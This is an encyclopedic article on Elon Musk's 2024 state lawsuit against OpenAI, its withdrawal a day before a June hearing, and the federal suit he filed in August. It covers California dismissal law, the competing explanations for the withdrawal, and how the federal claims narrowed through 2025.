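# Elon Musk's withdrawal of his state lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2024 and its refiling in federal court

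## The state lawsuit and the hearing set for 12 June 2024

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, sued the artificial intelligence company OpenAI twice in 2024. He filed the first case, the State suit (no. CGC-24-612746), in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February. He withdrew it on 11 June, the day before a scheduled hearing, without giving a reason. On 5 August he filed a larger case, the Federal suit, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In both cases he accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of taking his money for a charity and then running the charity as a business. A jury found in May 2026 that he had brought the Federal suit too late.

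Musk, Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over the federal suit, put Musk's gifts at about $38 million in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026); $12.7 million of that paid for office space. Musk claimed in his *Complaint* (2024) that he had given more than $44 million, which some news reports repeated. He resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but kept paying until September 2020. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019, and Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in it that July. Musk started a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

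### The complaint

Musk based the state suit on what he called the Founding Agreement. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman agreed in 2015 that the new laboratory would be a nonprofit developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a human) for the benefit of humanity. He said they also agreed that it would be open-source and would withhold technology only for safety, not for commercial reasons.

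Musk offered several documents that, he argued, recorded the "Founding Agreement", although no document has that title. One was the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015. Under its terms, the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", does not exist for anyone's private gain, and holds its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. Another was a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman proposed a laboratory whose technology a foundation would own and use "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Musk also attached OpenAI's launch announcement and described a 2017 quarrel in which he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless his colleagues committed to the nonprofit. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

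All the breaches Musk alleged took place in 2023. He said OpenAI had licensed GPT-4, the language model it released that March, exclusively to Microsoft, kept the model's design secret, and charged the public to use it. He also said it had given Microsoft a seat on the nonprofit's board, which he described elsewhere in the complaint as an observer's seat. He dated the breaches to 2023 even though the same complaint recounts the creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and the exclusive licence of an earlier model to Microsoft in September 2020.

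Musk brought five claims, beginning with breach of contract. As a fallback he claimed promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on the promise and suffered a loss as a result. For breach of fiduciary duty, he cited a California statute on charitable fundraising and argued that OpenAI owed him a duty to spend his gifts on the purposes for which he gave them. The unfair competition claim alleged that OpenAI had solicited donations under a false pretence. The last claim, for an accounting, would have made OpenAI show where the donated money and the technology built with it had gone. Musk tied all five claims to the same alleged promises, so a judge who found no promise would have had little left to try, except perhaps the duty under the fundraising statute.

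Musk asked the court to make OpenAI keep its research open to the public and to forbid the use of its assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or anyone else. He also asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI, so the ruling would have excluded GPT-4 from the licence, although Musk had not made Microsoft a defendant. He sought the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased system he knew of from press reports. He also sought repayment and damages, and promised to give any damages to charity.

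### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI first replied in public, publishing a set of Musk's old emails in a blog post on 5 March. Metz and Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, reported that Musk had supported turning OpenAI into a for-profit business and had insisted that it raise billions of dollars. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hits back at Elon Musk, saying he supported its for-profit ambitions* (2024) highlighted his acceptance that the work would take a "ton of money", and Reuters highlighted his wish for a merger in which Tesla would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". In a later timeline, OpenAI added that in autumn 2017 Musk had demanded majority equity, absolute control and the post of chief executive in the for-profit.

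These emails are awkward for Musk, because a man who believed that his partners had committed in 2015 to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit would not obviously spend 2017 discussing how to change that. But the fuller record from the federal suit is more mixed. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had insisted throughout those talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour a for-profit affiliate.

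OpenAI's lawyers were blunter in court. "There is no Founding Agreement, or any agreement at all with Musk", they wrote on 6 March in *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024). They argued that the certificate and the emails contained no promise to Musk on their face, and that he had invented a contract to lay claim to OpenAI's success after leaving it. On 27 March they filed a demurrer and a motion to strike parts of the complaint. Law360's *‘Make Believe’ Can’t Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024) reported that they called the agreement "make believe" and also objected that the complaint was too vague for anyone to know what Musk was alleging.

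### The contract claim under a demurrer

A demurrer is a California defendant's request to throw out a complaint because, even if the facts it alleges are true, they give the plaintiff no right to sue. The judge hears no witnesses and weighs no evidence. The Bay Area news site Local News Matters explained, when Musk answered OpenAI's demurrer, that the judge must accept the plaintiff's version of the facts unless it amounts to unsupported conclusions. OpenAI's published emails therefore had little relevance to the demurrer, because they concerned whether Musk's story was true.

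A contract claim in California requires a contract, performance by the plaintiff, a breach by the defendant and a resulting loss. Musk could meet the last three requirements fairly easily at this stage. He had described his payments and recruiting, the GPT-4 licence and the secrecy around the model, and had alleged damage, if only in general terms. The claim therefore depended mostly on whether he had described a contract.

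That requires definite promises between identifiable parties, and Musk's papers were weak on both points. Jonathan Levy signed the certificate as incorporator, and it does not mention Musk. Its open-source clause commits OpenAI only to "seek" openness "when applicable", which is much looser than the promise Musk described. The email exchange looks more like a bargain, since one man proposes terms and another accepts them. But it took place more than five months before OpenAI, Inc. existed, and the lines Musk quoted do not promise to publish source code or mention his money.

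OpenAI's lawyers overreached on one point when they wrote in March that Musk had nowhere alleged any condition on his donations that tied OpenAI to a particular business plan. Musk did allege, in his promissory estoppel claim, that he gave "on the condition that OpenAI would remain a non-profit". The allegation is a single sentence with no supporting document, and a judge might have treated it as a conclusion.

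Musk filed his reply on 10 April. He argued that a contract can consist of several documents rather than a single signed one, and that a court reads them together to find what the parties intended. According to Local News Matters, he cited an earlier case in which the terms of a corporate charter had supported a contract claim. He added that the existence of a contract was a disputed fact, which a court should settle only after the two sides had exchanged evidence. The parties' conduct can also support such an argument, because California law recognises contracts formed by conduct, and OpenAI had accepted Musk's money for years.

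The 2017 dispute was probably Musk's best evidence of a bargain. He had offered to keep funding OpenAI in return for a firm commitment to the nonprofit, Altman had given him an assurance, and Musk had kept paying. This resembles an exchange, but it happened two years after the supposed founding bargain and concerned only the nonprofit form, not open source.

Joe Dworetzky, who covered the case for Local News Matters after more than 35 years as a practising lawyer, called the demurrer a fairly low bar for a plaintiff and thought it unlikely to end the case. He expected the judge to narrow the case, or to dismiss it and let Musk amend his complaint. Jason Lohr, a San Francisco lawyer quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Elon vs. OpenAI*, also thought Musk would probably survive the demurrer. Most legal experts considered the claims unlikely to succeed, according to *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker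 OpenAI without explanation*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. But a plaintiff can survive a demurrer and still lose at trial, so that view is poor evidence that Musk was about to lose in June.

In its motion to strike, OpenAI asked the court to remove the requests for rulings on AGI if any of the complaint survived. Musk could therefore have kept his contract claim and still lost the part of the case that had drawn most attention. "Musk does not even know what Q* is", OpenAI's lawyers wrote, and they argued that a court should not decide whether an unfinished technology has reached human level. Musk answered that OpenAI's board would never declare that it had reached AGI, so a court that waited for finished technology would never rule on the question.

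Whether Musk could sue again on the same claims depended on how the case ended. A judge who upholds a demurrer often lets the plaintiff amend the complaint. If the judge refuses, the case ends in a judgment that generally bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claims again, which lawyers call dismissal with prejudice. Musk's withdrawal on 11 June was a dismissal without prejudice, which left him free to refile them.

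### The docket from March to June

Before filing the demurrer, OpenAI asked for the case to go to a specialist judge. California courts can label a lawsuit "complex" when it needs unusually close management, and one judge then handles it from start to finish. OpenAI gave three grounds in its application of 6 March: the number of motions to come, the supervision that any orders Musk won would require, and discovery, the compelled exchange of documents and testimony. Discovery was the most contentious of these because Musk now owned a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers predicted that he would use the suit to get at its proprietary records and technology. They wanted a judge who would keep his demands in check. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent".

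Musk opposed complex status for the case. Lohr told Gazetteer SF that Musk wanted to argue a simple story about a broken promise and "stay out of the weeds", while OpenAI wanted to get into the details. The defendants' own application shows that they asked for complex status, although Local News Matters reported in late April that they opposed it. The court sided with OpenAI on 18 April and assigned the case to Judge Ethan Schulman, one of two San Francisco judges who handled complex civil litigation. The order also postponed a hearing on OpenAI's attempt to end the case from late April until the summer.

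Schulman had the case for less than three weeks. On 3 May, the fifteenth and last day allowed, Musk's lawyers asked for his removal in *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman* (2024), under a rule that gives each side one such challenge. The rule requires no proof of bias, only a sworn statement that the lawyer believes the judge to be prejudiced. Musk's lawyer Iian Jablon signed one that gives no particulars. Schulman stepped aside on 6 May. Local News Matters' *Judge assigned to handle Musk AI litigation abruptly disqualifies himself* presented this as a surprise, but the motion almost certainly explains it. OpenAI's demurrer, filed nearly six weeks earlier, now needed a new judge.

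### What the court had listed for 12 June

News reports disagree about what was scheduled for the day after Musk withdrew the lawsuit. In the Reuters report *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI*, Scarcella (2024) wrote that a judge "was prepared to hear OpenAI's bid to dismiss the lawsuit". CNBC reported the same. PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Drops Lawsuit Against OpenAI One Day Before Hearing* and CryptoSlate's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI* repeated CNBC's account, so they are not independent confirmation. The Associated Press mentioned only a hearing "on the case", while the trade publication AI News (2024) described an informal conference about discovery.

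Reuters and CNBC are probably right that the court had listed the demurrer for 12 June. The demurrer was still awaiting a hearing, and the April postponement had moved it to the summer, which fits a date in mid-June. The court may also have scheduled a discovery conference for that day. Only *AI News* reported one, but its detail is oddly specific for a mistake, and the discovery dispute that OpenAI had predicted in March would have given the parties plenty to discuss. California judges who manage complex cases often hold such conferences, and they often hear several matters on one day. The Associated Press wording is loose enough to fit either version, and none of these reports quotes the docket entry that would settle the point. When Musk's lawyers requested dismissal on 11 June, no judge had yet ruled on whether the Founding Agreement could support a lawsuit.

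## The dismissal of 11 June 2024 and the explanations offered for it

On Tuesday 11 June 2024, Musk's lawyers filed a four-page pre-printed form with the San Francisco court to dismiss the whole state suit without prejudice. They gave no reason. CryptoSlate described a second filing from the same day, a notice that the court had entered the dismissal. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Chooses to Abandon Suit Against OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2024) appeared at 1:46 pm San Francisco time.

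Neither side explained the dismissal. Scarcella, ABC News and Local News Matters sought comment and got no immediate reply. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk drops OpenAI lawsuit without explanation* (2024) noted that Musk had not justified the move on his social media platform either, although he had loudly criticised OpenAI's new partnership with Apple the day before.

The court still held a session on 12 June, which the Associated Press called a "status hearing". The version of its report carried by the local station ABC17 News said that neither Musk nor his lawyers had "bothered" to come. His lawyers had nothing left to argue, though, because a valid dismissal by the plaintiff ends the court's power to make further orders in the case. The dismissal also meant that the San Francisco court would not decide whether OpenAI was keeping to its charter. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta,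 had the power to investigate that question himself, but Local News Matters found no sign in the court records that he had tried to join Musk's case.

### The right to dismiss and its limits

Musk could drop the case without a judge's permission. Under *Section 581* of the California Code of Civil Procedure (2012), a plaintiff can end a case, with or without prejudice, by written request to the court clerk any time before trial starts. A trial starts with the opening statement or, if there is none, with the first witness's oath or the first piece of evidence. After that, a judge must normally dismiss with prejudice. The court had not set a trial date when Musk challenged Judge Schulman in May, so on the wording of the statute he was well within the time limit.

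California's courts read "trial" more broadly than that, to stop plaintiffs from waiting to see which way a judge is leaning, withdrawing if it looks bad, and trying again before another judge. Richardson (1981), in *Wells v. Marina City Properties, Inc*, held for the California Supreme Court that a ruling on a demurrer can count as a trial, because it decides a question of law that may finish the case. Wells had lost a demurrer but had permission to amend his complaint. He let the deadline pass, then filed a dismissal without prejudice a day after the defendants asked the court to end the case for good. The court held that he was too late. Richardson added, in a remark that wasn't necessary to the decision, that a plaintiff keeps the right to dismiss until the judge upholds the demurrer.

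Judged by that remark alone, Musk's dismissal on 11 June was valid. But many California judges publish a tentative ruling before the hearing to tell the lawyers how they expect to rule. In *Groth Bros. v. Gallagher* (2002), a plaintiff tried to exploit this. On 18 April 2000, a judge in Alameda County tentatively upheld a demurrer without permission to amend. The plaintiff, who had never filed an opposition, dismissed the case without prejudice the next morning. The plaintiff's lawyer then attended the hearing only to say that the judge no longer had the power to rule. The judge agreed, but the California Court of Appeal ordered him to cancel the dismissal and enter judgment for the defendant.

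An earlier appeal court had reached the opposite result in *Datner v. Mann Theatres* (1983). The judge had told the lawyers in chambers that he thought the demurrer was sound, the plaintiff withdrew before the hearing, and the appeal court let the dismissal stand. The California Court of Appeal pointed out in *Groth* that *Datner* came before California formally adopted tentative rulings statewide in 1992.

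A later test partly explains the two results. Quoting an earlier case, the California Court of Appeal said in *Gogri v. Jack in the Box Inc* (2008) that a dismissal comes too late if the court has given "a public and formal indication" of the legal merits, or if the plaintiff's own procedural failure has made defeat inevitable. The judge in *Datner* had spoken only in chambers. The plaintiff in *Groth* had a tentative ruling against him and had filed no opposition. In *Pielstick v. Midfirst Bank* (2014), the plaintiff asked to dismiss after the demurrer hearing had begun and the judge had twice postponed its completion. The court held that he was also too late, though he could have dismissed the case at any time before the hearing started.

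Musk had opposed OpenAI's demurrer in April, so he had not defaulted as the plaintiff in *Groth* had. His main risk was a tentative ruling against him. It is unclear whether the judge planned to issue one, and neither Scarcella nor Local News Matters mentioned it. The Alameda court in *Groth* released its tentative rulings after 5 pm on the day before a hearing. If the San Francisco judge followed a similar timetable, Musk withdrew several hours before a ruling could have appeared. Had there been a ruling in OpenAI's favour, its lawyers would also have had good reason to publicise it and to cite *Groth* to try to undo the dismissal.

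### What another day could have cost

If Musk had gone ahead with the hearing and won, he could still have withdrawn the following week on the same terms.

The judge could instead have upheld the demurrer but let Musk amend his complaint, one of the outcomes Dworetzky had predicted. Under *Wells*, Musk could still have dismissed the case without prejudice until the deadline for amending passed. But OpenAI would then have had a ruling that his complaint failed to describe a contract. Its lawyers could have quoted that ruling against him in any later case, although it would not have bound another judge.

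Musk's main risk was a ruling that upheld the demurrer without permission to amend. He would have lost the right to withdraw the case and start again, and would have had to appeal instead. A federal court would have had to give the judgment the same force as a California court would. But Richardson stressed that such a judgment settles only whether the facts in the complaint give a right to sue, so a plaintiff who can add new facts that cure the defect may bring another case. Musk might therefore have been able to sue later for fraud on a fuller set of facts. OpenAI would certainly have argued that this was the same case, and that dispute could have taken months before a court considered the merits.

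Waiting until after the argument to decide would have been risky for Musk, because *Pielstick* suggests that he might have lost his right to dismiss without prejudice once the judge was hearing the demurrer. On 11 June he could still withdraw freely, and the only legal disadvantage was the time he lost under the statute of limitations.

### Toberoff's advice

Marc Toberoff, the lawyer who later took over the case, saw a similar danger, according to *The Overlord's Underdog*, a *Vanity Fair* profile of him (Dotan, 2026). He wanted to file a new and bigger case and worried that a ruling against Musk would damage it. Toberoff, a copyright litigator and film producer, had just begun advising Musk's legal team on the recommendation of the talent agent Ari Emanuel, a friend of both men. The profile describes him insisting by phone, at six in the morning on the day before the hearing, that Musk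 withdraw the suit immediately.

This account describes the decision directly and fits the other evidence. Bloomberg Law reported the dismissal less than eight hours after the time Dotan gives for the call, and Musk then filed a bigger case, as Toberoff had in mind. But Dotan does not name his source for the scene, and he had interviewed Toberoff several times. The story also flatters Toberoff by presenting him as the newcomer who spotted a danger that Musk's existing lawyers at Irell & Manella had apparently missed. Dotan does not identify the person on the other end of the line or describe Musk's thinking. The account is therefore good evidence of what Toberoff advised but weaker evidence of why Musk agreed, although the speed of the withdrawal suggests that he found the advice persuasive.

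Toberoff's advice made sense even if Musk's case was likely to survive the hearing, as Lohr and Dworetzky expected. Someone who plans to replace a complaint gains very little if the court upholds the old one, and can lose a lot if the court rejects it. Other lawyers were more sceptical about the case. PYMNTS reported that experts consulted by CNBC thought the suit had a questionable foundation because the parties had never all signed a formal agreement.

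Musk could have asked the court for permission to amend the state complaint instead of withdrawing it. He would then have stayed in the same court, and OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that he was changing his account to escape their demurrer. Withdrawing let him choose a new court as well as new claims.

Toberoff commented on the earlier case when he filed the federal suit in August, 55 days after the dismissal. "The previous suit lacked teeth", he told the New York Times, as quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk drags OpenAI into federal court*, adding that he did not believe in the tooth fairy. According to PYMNTS, he told Reuters that the earlier case was a "Goldfish", and Dotan reports the rest of the comparison, that the new suit was a great white shark. In Axios' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman again* (2024), he called the claims and remedies in the two suits "like chalk and cheese".

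Toberoff made those remarks to promote his own complaint, and criticizing the work of the lawyers he had replaced was an easy way to do it. He described what was wrong with the first case, but that doesn't fully explain why Musk dropped it on that particular day, since the complaint had been just as weak in March. The two explanations are more convincing together, because the approaching hearing accounts for the date and the plan for a larger case accounts for what followed.

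The 55-day gap between the withdrawal and the refiling supports this reading. The new complaint was 83 pages, nearly double the length of the old one, according to CNN's *Elon Musk files new lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Maruf, 2024). A new lawyer could write that in eight weeks, but probably not if Musk had spent much of that time deciding whether to sue again. Toberoff did not formally take over until some weeks after the withdrawal, so the new complaint was probably still a rough idea when Musk decided to drop the first suit.

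Musk's choice of a dismissal without prejudice is weak evidence that he was planning a second lawsuit. He lost nothing by it, and almost any plaintiff would have made the same choice, including one who was tired of the case. His silence is no better evidence. A lawyer planning a second lawsuit would tell his client not to discuss the first, but a client who had given up might also prefer not to talk about it.

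### Settlement, Apple and discovery

Musk and OpenAI almost certainly did not reach a settlement. Bloomberg Law noted that the filing contained no details of one, and WOKV (2024), a Florida radio station, relayed the Hollywood Reporter's reading that "without prejudice" meant that the two sides had not settled. That reading goes a little too far, since parties can agree to end a case in whatever form they like. But a defendant who settles will nearly always insist that the plaintiff cannot bring the case again, and Musk brought his again in August. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*, responded that Musk had "subsequently withdrawn" the first case and that his old emails still spoke for themselves. The spokesperson did not mention a settlement, though OpenAI would have had good reason to bring one up.

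Some coverage linked the withdrawal to Apple. On 10 June Apple announced that it would build OpenAI's ChatGPT into its operating systems. AI News reported that Musk called this "an unacceptable security violation" and threatened to ban Apple's products from his businesses. He also said that Apple had no idea what happened to users' data once OpenAI had it. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* paired the two events in its headline. AI News suggested that Musk might be turning to his own AI business and taking his complaints about OpenAI to social media rather than the courts.

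The suggestion that Musk dropped the lawsuit out of anger at OpenAI's deal with Apple was speculation, and it became less plausible when he sued again by August. It was never clear why anger at the deal would lead him to drop a lawsuit against OpenAI, when if anything it gave him a reason to continue. Apple's event and the court hearing fell in the same week by coincidence, since Apple chose one date and the court chose the other.

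A more cynical version of the business theory would be that Musk dropped the lawsuit because it had already helped xAI raise money. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Gazetteer SF in April that Musk might be suing partly for that purpose, though he said he had no inside knowledge. In May, xAI raised $6 billion at a valuation of $24 billion, as Scarcella reported. But Lemley was only discussing why Musk had sued, and the theory doesn't explain the second lawsuit. Lemley also said xAI would benefit if Musk could "hobble" OpenAI, which was a reason to continue the case.

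The idea that Musk wanted to escape discovery has slightly better support, because AI News reported that an informal conference on discovery was scheduled for the next day. In March, OpenAI had feared that Musk would use discovery against it, but Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk*, reported that OpenAI had also threatened to reveal evidence that could damage Musk. Discovery would also have required Musk to hand over his own records about OpenAI, and quite possibly to answer questions under oath about xAI.

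Musk accepted those risks again when he refiled, so he was not trying to avoid discovery permanently. Discovery in the federal suit eventually helped him, because his lawyers obtained private notes in which Brockman had written about getting "out from Elon" and about what might make him a billionaire. Toberoff told Dotan that the notes were "basically a confessional". Musk may have wanted to delay discovery until he had a stronger complaint. That would be consistent with Toberoff's advice, but it is a guess.

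### The published emails

Maruf wrote twice that Musk withdrew the suit after OpenAI published his old emails. The order is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that the emails caused the withdrawal, which Maruf did not show. OpenAI published them on 5 March, 98 days before Musk withdrew. In between, his lawyers fought the complex designation, filed an opposition to the demurrer and had a judge removed from the case. A plaintiff looking for a way out of an embarrassing lawsuit would not usually do all that. Withdrawing also could not make the emails private again, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to them as soon as Musk filed the second suit.

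The emails may still have mattered indirectly. They had little bearing on the demurrer, but at trial they would have been some of OpenAI's best evidence against the claim that it had simply broken a contract. Any lawyer reviewing the case in June would have foreseen this, and it was a reason to rewrite the complaint before a judge ruled on the original.

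## The federal complaint of August 2024 and what became of its claims

In the complaint he filed on 5 August 2024, Musk retold the founding of OpenAI and called its charitable purpose "the hook for Altman's long con". His central accusation was now that Altman and Brockman had deceived him from the beginning, whereas in February he had accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement.

| | State suit, 29 February 2024 | Federal suit, 5 August 2024 |
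|---|---|---|
| Court | San Francisco Superior Court | US District Court, Northern District of California |
| Lawyers | Irell & Manella | Toberoff & Associates |
| Length | 35 pages, plus exhibits | 83 pages |
| Claims | 5, all under California law | 15, under federal and California law |
| Defendants | Altman, Brockman and 8 OpenAI entities | Altman, Brockman and 22 OpenAI entities |
| Main theory | OpenAI broke the Founding Agreement in 2023 | Altman and Brockman never meant to keep their promises |
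| Main remedies | Orders to keep research open and bar private profit; rulings that GPT-4 and Q* are AGI; repayment; damages, to go to charity | Triple and punitive damages; a trust over profits traceable to Musk's gifts; cancellation of Microsoft's licence |

In the August list of remedies, Musk dropped his promise to give any damages to charity. He asked instead for a constructive trust, an order that the defendants hold for him any profits and assets traceable to his gifts. Since he put OpenAI's value at $100 billion, the trust could have been worth far more than the gifts. He also asked the court to cancel Microsoft's licence, and kept his request for a ruling on AGI only as a fallback. Microsoft was still not a defendant, and a court would be reluctant to cancel a contract when one of the companies that signed it was not part of the case.

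### From a broken agreement to fraud

The first of the fifteen claims was promissory fraud, which means making a promise with no intention of keeping it. This claim suited Musk's evidence better than breach of contract did, because he no longer had to show that some emails and a corporate charter formed a binding agreement. He did have to show that he reasonably relied on promises from Altman and Brockman, that he lost money as a result, and that the two men had not intended to keep those promises when they made them years earlier.

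Musk also kept the contract theory, but revised it and moved it to the sixth, seventh and eighth claims. In February he had alleged an agreement among himself, Altman and Brockman. In August he alleged one between himself and Altman, made in their 2015 correspondence, which OpenAI, Inc. later adopted. This change addressed the problem that the nonprofit did not exist when the two men exchanged their emails in June 2015. In the alternative, he pleaded an implied-in-fact contract, meaning one formed by conduct.

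The fraud and contract claims are hard to reconcile. Musk supported the implied contract claim by saying that Altman and OpenAI had at first kept their side of the bargain by publishing their research, and he still dated the breach to 2023. His fraud claims alleged that they had never intended to keep it. The law lets a plaintiff plead inconsistent theories, and someone committing fraud may behave well for years. Still, several years of open publication is some evidence that OpenAI's founders meant what they said in 2015.

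### The racketeering claim

Musk's most ambitious addition was a claim under RICO, the federal racketeering law, which lets private parties sue over a pattern of crimes listed in the statute, such as wire fraud. The section he relied on forbids a person to conduct an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of racketeering activity. He had to show each element of that offense and that the pattern had injured him.

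Musk alleged that the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., was the RICO enterprise. RICO requires the enterprise and the wrongdoer to be different, so he described the nonprofit as an organisation that others had taken over and did not sue it on this claim. He sued Altman, Brockman and the for-profit affiliates, alleging that the two men conducted the nonprofit's affairs as its officers and that the affiliates had absorbed so much of its staff and research that they effectively ran it too.

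Musk alleged wire fraud as the racketeering activity, which requires a scheme to defraud and the use of interstate electronic communications to carry it out. He listed eight communications, from Altman's email of 25 May 2015 proposing an AI laboratory to the March 2019 announcement of the for-profit subsidiary. He also included a table of 53 payments, totalling $44,563,500, that he said he had made in response to such assurances.

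A pattern of racketeering requires at least two related crimes, which must either extend over a substantial period or threaten to continue. Musk alleged that the acts had the same purpose, victims and method, and had continued since March 2015. He said they would go on because OpenAI kept forming new for-profit companies while advertising a nonprofit mission. The injury he claimed was the loss of the money he had given. A successful RICO plaintiff recovers three times the loss plus legal fees, so on Musk's figures the claim was worth about $134 million. A second RICO claim accused the same defendants of conspiring to commit these acts.

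The racketeering claim depended on the wire fraud claim, and both failed if Altman and Brockman had meant their promises when they made them. Musk's own payment table shows that he had paid about $34 million before 21 September 2017, when Altman assured him of his enthusiasm for the nonprofit structure. Brockman's private notes about abandoning that structure, which became Musk's best evidence of deceit, date from the same autumn. If the fraud began then, it could have cost Musk only about $10 million.

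### The route into federal court

Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases, and a dispute over a broken promise in California normally belongs in state court. A plaintiff with a claim under a federal statute can sue in federal court, which may also decide state-law claims arising from the same events under what is called supplemental jurisdiction. Musk's two RICO claims and his false advertising claim under the Lanham Act, a federal trademark and advertising law, allowed the court to hear his California claims. He also cited the Declaratory Judgment Act, but that law provides a remedy and does not itself give courts the power to hear a case.

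Besides his federal claims, Musk had a second possible basis for suing in federal court. Federal courts can hear state-law disputes worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states, and Musk lived in Texas while Altman and Brockman lived in California. But a partnership or limited liability company counts as a citizen of every state to which its members belong. Musk stated where OpenAI's affiliates were formed and based, not who their members were, and a single Texan member could have ruled out this basis. In November, Musk eliminated it by adding xAI as a plaintiff, because xAI had its principal place of business in San Francisco and was therefore a citizen of California, like Altman. After that, the case could stay in federal court only on the basis of its federal claims.

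### The defendants in August

Eight of the 22 OpenAI entities that Musk sued in August, including the nonprofit, had been defendants in the state suit. The other 14 were new:

- OpenAI Investment LLC
- Three entities behind the venture fund through which OpenAI backs young companies: the partnership OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P., and two companies, OpenAI Startup Fund GP I and OpenAI Startup Fund Management
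- OpenAI Startup Fund SPV GP I, II, III and IV, L.L.C., and OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I, II, III and IV, L.P., which are special-purpose vehicles of the same fund
- Aestas Management Company, LLC and Aestas, LLC

Six of the special-purpose vehicles were formed in April and May 2024, while the state suit was pending, so Musk could not have named them in February. The longer list of defendants added little to the substance of the case, but it supported his description of an "opaque web" of for-profit companies and made it harder for OpenAI to argue that the assets he wanted were held by a company he had not sued.

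### OpenAI's reply and the November amendment

In October 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the federal suit. Its lawyers wrote that Musk had taken "the carcass of the 'Founding Agreement'" and "larded" it with allegations of fraud, racketeering and false advertising. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim*, reported that the lawyers also mocked him for putting the agreement in lower case and moving it to the back of the complaint. He had done both, but the mockery was less fair as a legal argument, because a promise can be fraudulent even if it never became a contract. OpenAI's more serious objection was that Musk had not alleged the facts that fraud requires.

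Hetzner consulted two law professors, who disagreed about the new claims. Brian Quinn of Boston College expected a judge to throw the case out at the first opportunity. He said that donors who sue charities over the use of their gifts always lose, and that a charity that changes course years later has not committed fraud unless it was already planning the change when it took the money. Luís Calderón Gómez of Cardozo Law School thought the change of strategy had improved Musk's chances. He suggested that Musk present himself less as a donor than as a co-founder with a binding document, though Musk had failed to produce one.

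Musk answered on 14 November with the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024), which replaced the complaint OpenAI had attacked and pleaded 26 claims over 107 pages. Musk and Zilis conceded that some of OpenAI's promises were "matters of degree", but argued that its conduct had now removed any doubt about its intentions. They pointed to three developments since August: OpenAI had begun converting itself fully into a for-profit company, with a two-year deadline; OpenAI and Microsoft were pressing investors not to fund competitors such as xAI; and safety researchers were leaving OpenAI in large numbers. These arguments mostly concerned OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and did little to show what Altman had intended in 2015.

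This amendment added Microsoft as a defendant, along with Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had been the company's observer on OpenAI's board. Musk also added Bonta, California's attorney general, to the case because one new claim, for self-dealing, required his presence and he had not agreed to be a plaintiff. xAI and Shivon Zilis joined Musk as plaintiffs. Zilis, a former OpenAI director who worked for Musk, sued on the nonprofit's behalf. The amendment removed OpenAI Investment LLC as a defendant.

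Eight of the 26 claims were antitrust or related competition claims, which mainly concerned xAI's position as a rival. Musk also added a claim for breach of charitable trust, alleging that OpenAI had diverted money from the stated charitable purpose it was given for. He had not pleaded this claim under that name in either earlier complaint. He dropped his separate claim for a ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

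### The narrowing of the case in 2025

Gonzalez Rogers first considered the expanded case when Musk asked her to stop OpenAI's conversion while the suit continued. She refused in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she found "no direct evidence" that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to organise a boycott of rivals, and held that Microsoft's large investment did not prove one. Musk had also argued, according to OpenAI (2026), that the conversion lacked proper approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

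In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who creates a charitable trust can enforce it, a ruling that mattered more in the long run. The defendants had argued in their motions to dismiss that Musk had no right to sue over OpenAI's use of its assets, and Quinn had said that this kind of claim always fails. Gonzalez Rogers confirmed the ruling in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

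On 4 April she split the case into two phases. The first covered Musk's dispute with OpenAI over its founding promises, along with related claims against Microsoft. She left the antitrust, unfair competition and federal advertising claims for the second. As a result, the claims that went to trial first all arose under California law, although the case had entered federal court through federal statutes.

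After a further ruling in May on the motions to dismiss, Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) reduced the 26 claims to 21. It omitted aiding and abetting fraud, false advertising under California law, and the three claims concerning breaches of duty to OpenAI, Inc. Zilis, who had sued only on the nonprofit's behalf, was no longer a plaintiff. The two RICO claims were still in the complaint on 22 May, but they were gone by the following January. Gonzalez Rogers listed them in neither phase, so no jury heard evidence on them. The claim under the Clayton Act against people who serve on the boards of competing companies and the claim for breach of an express contract were also gone by January.

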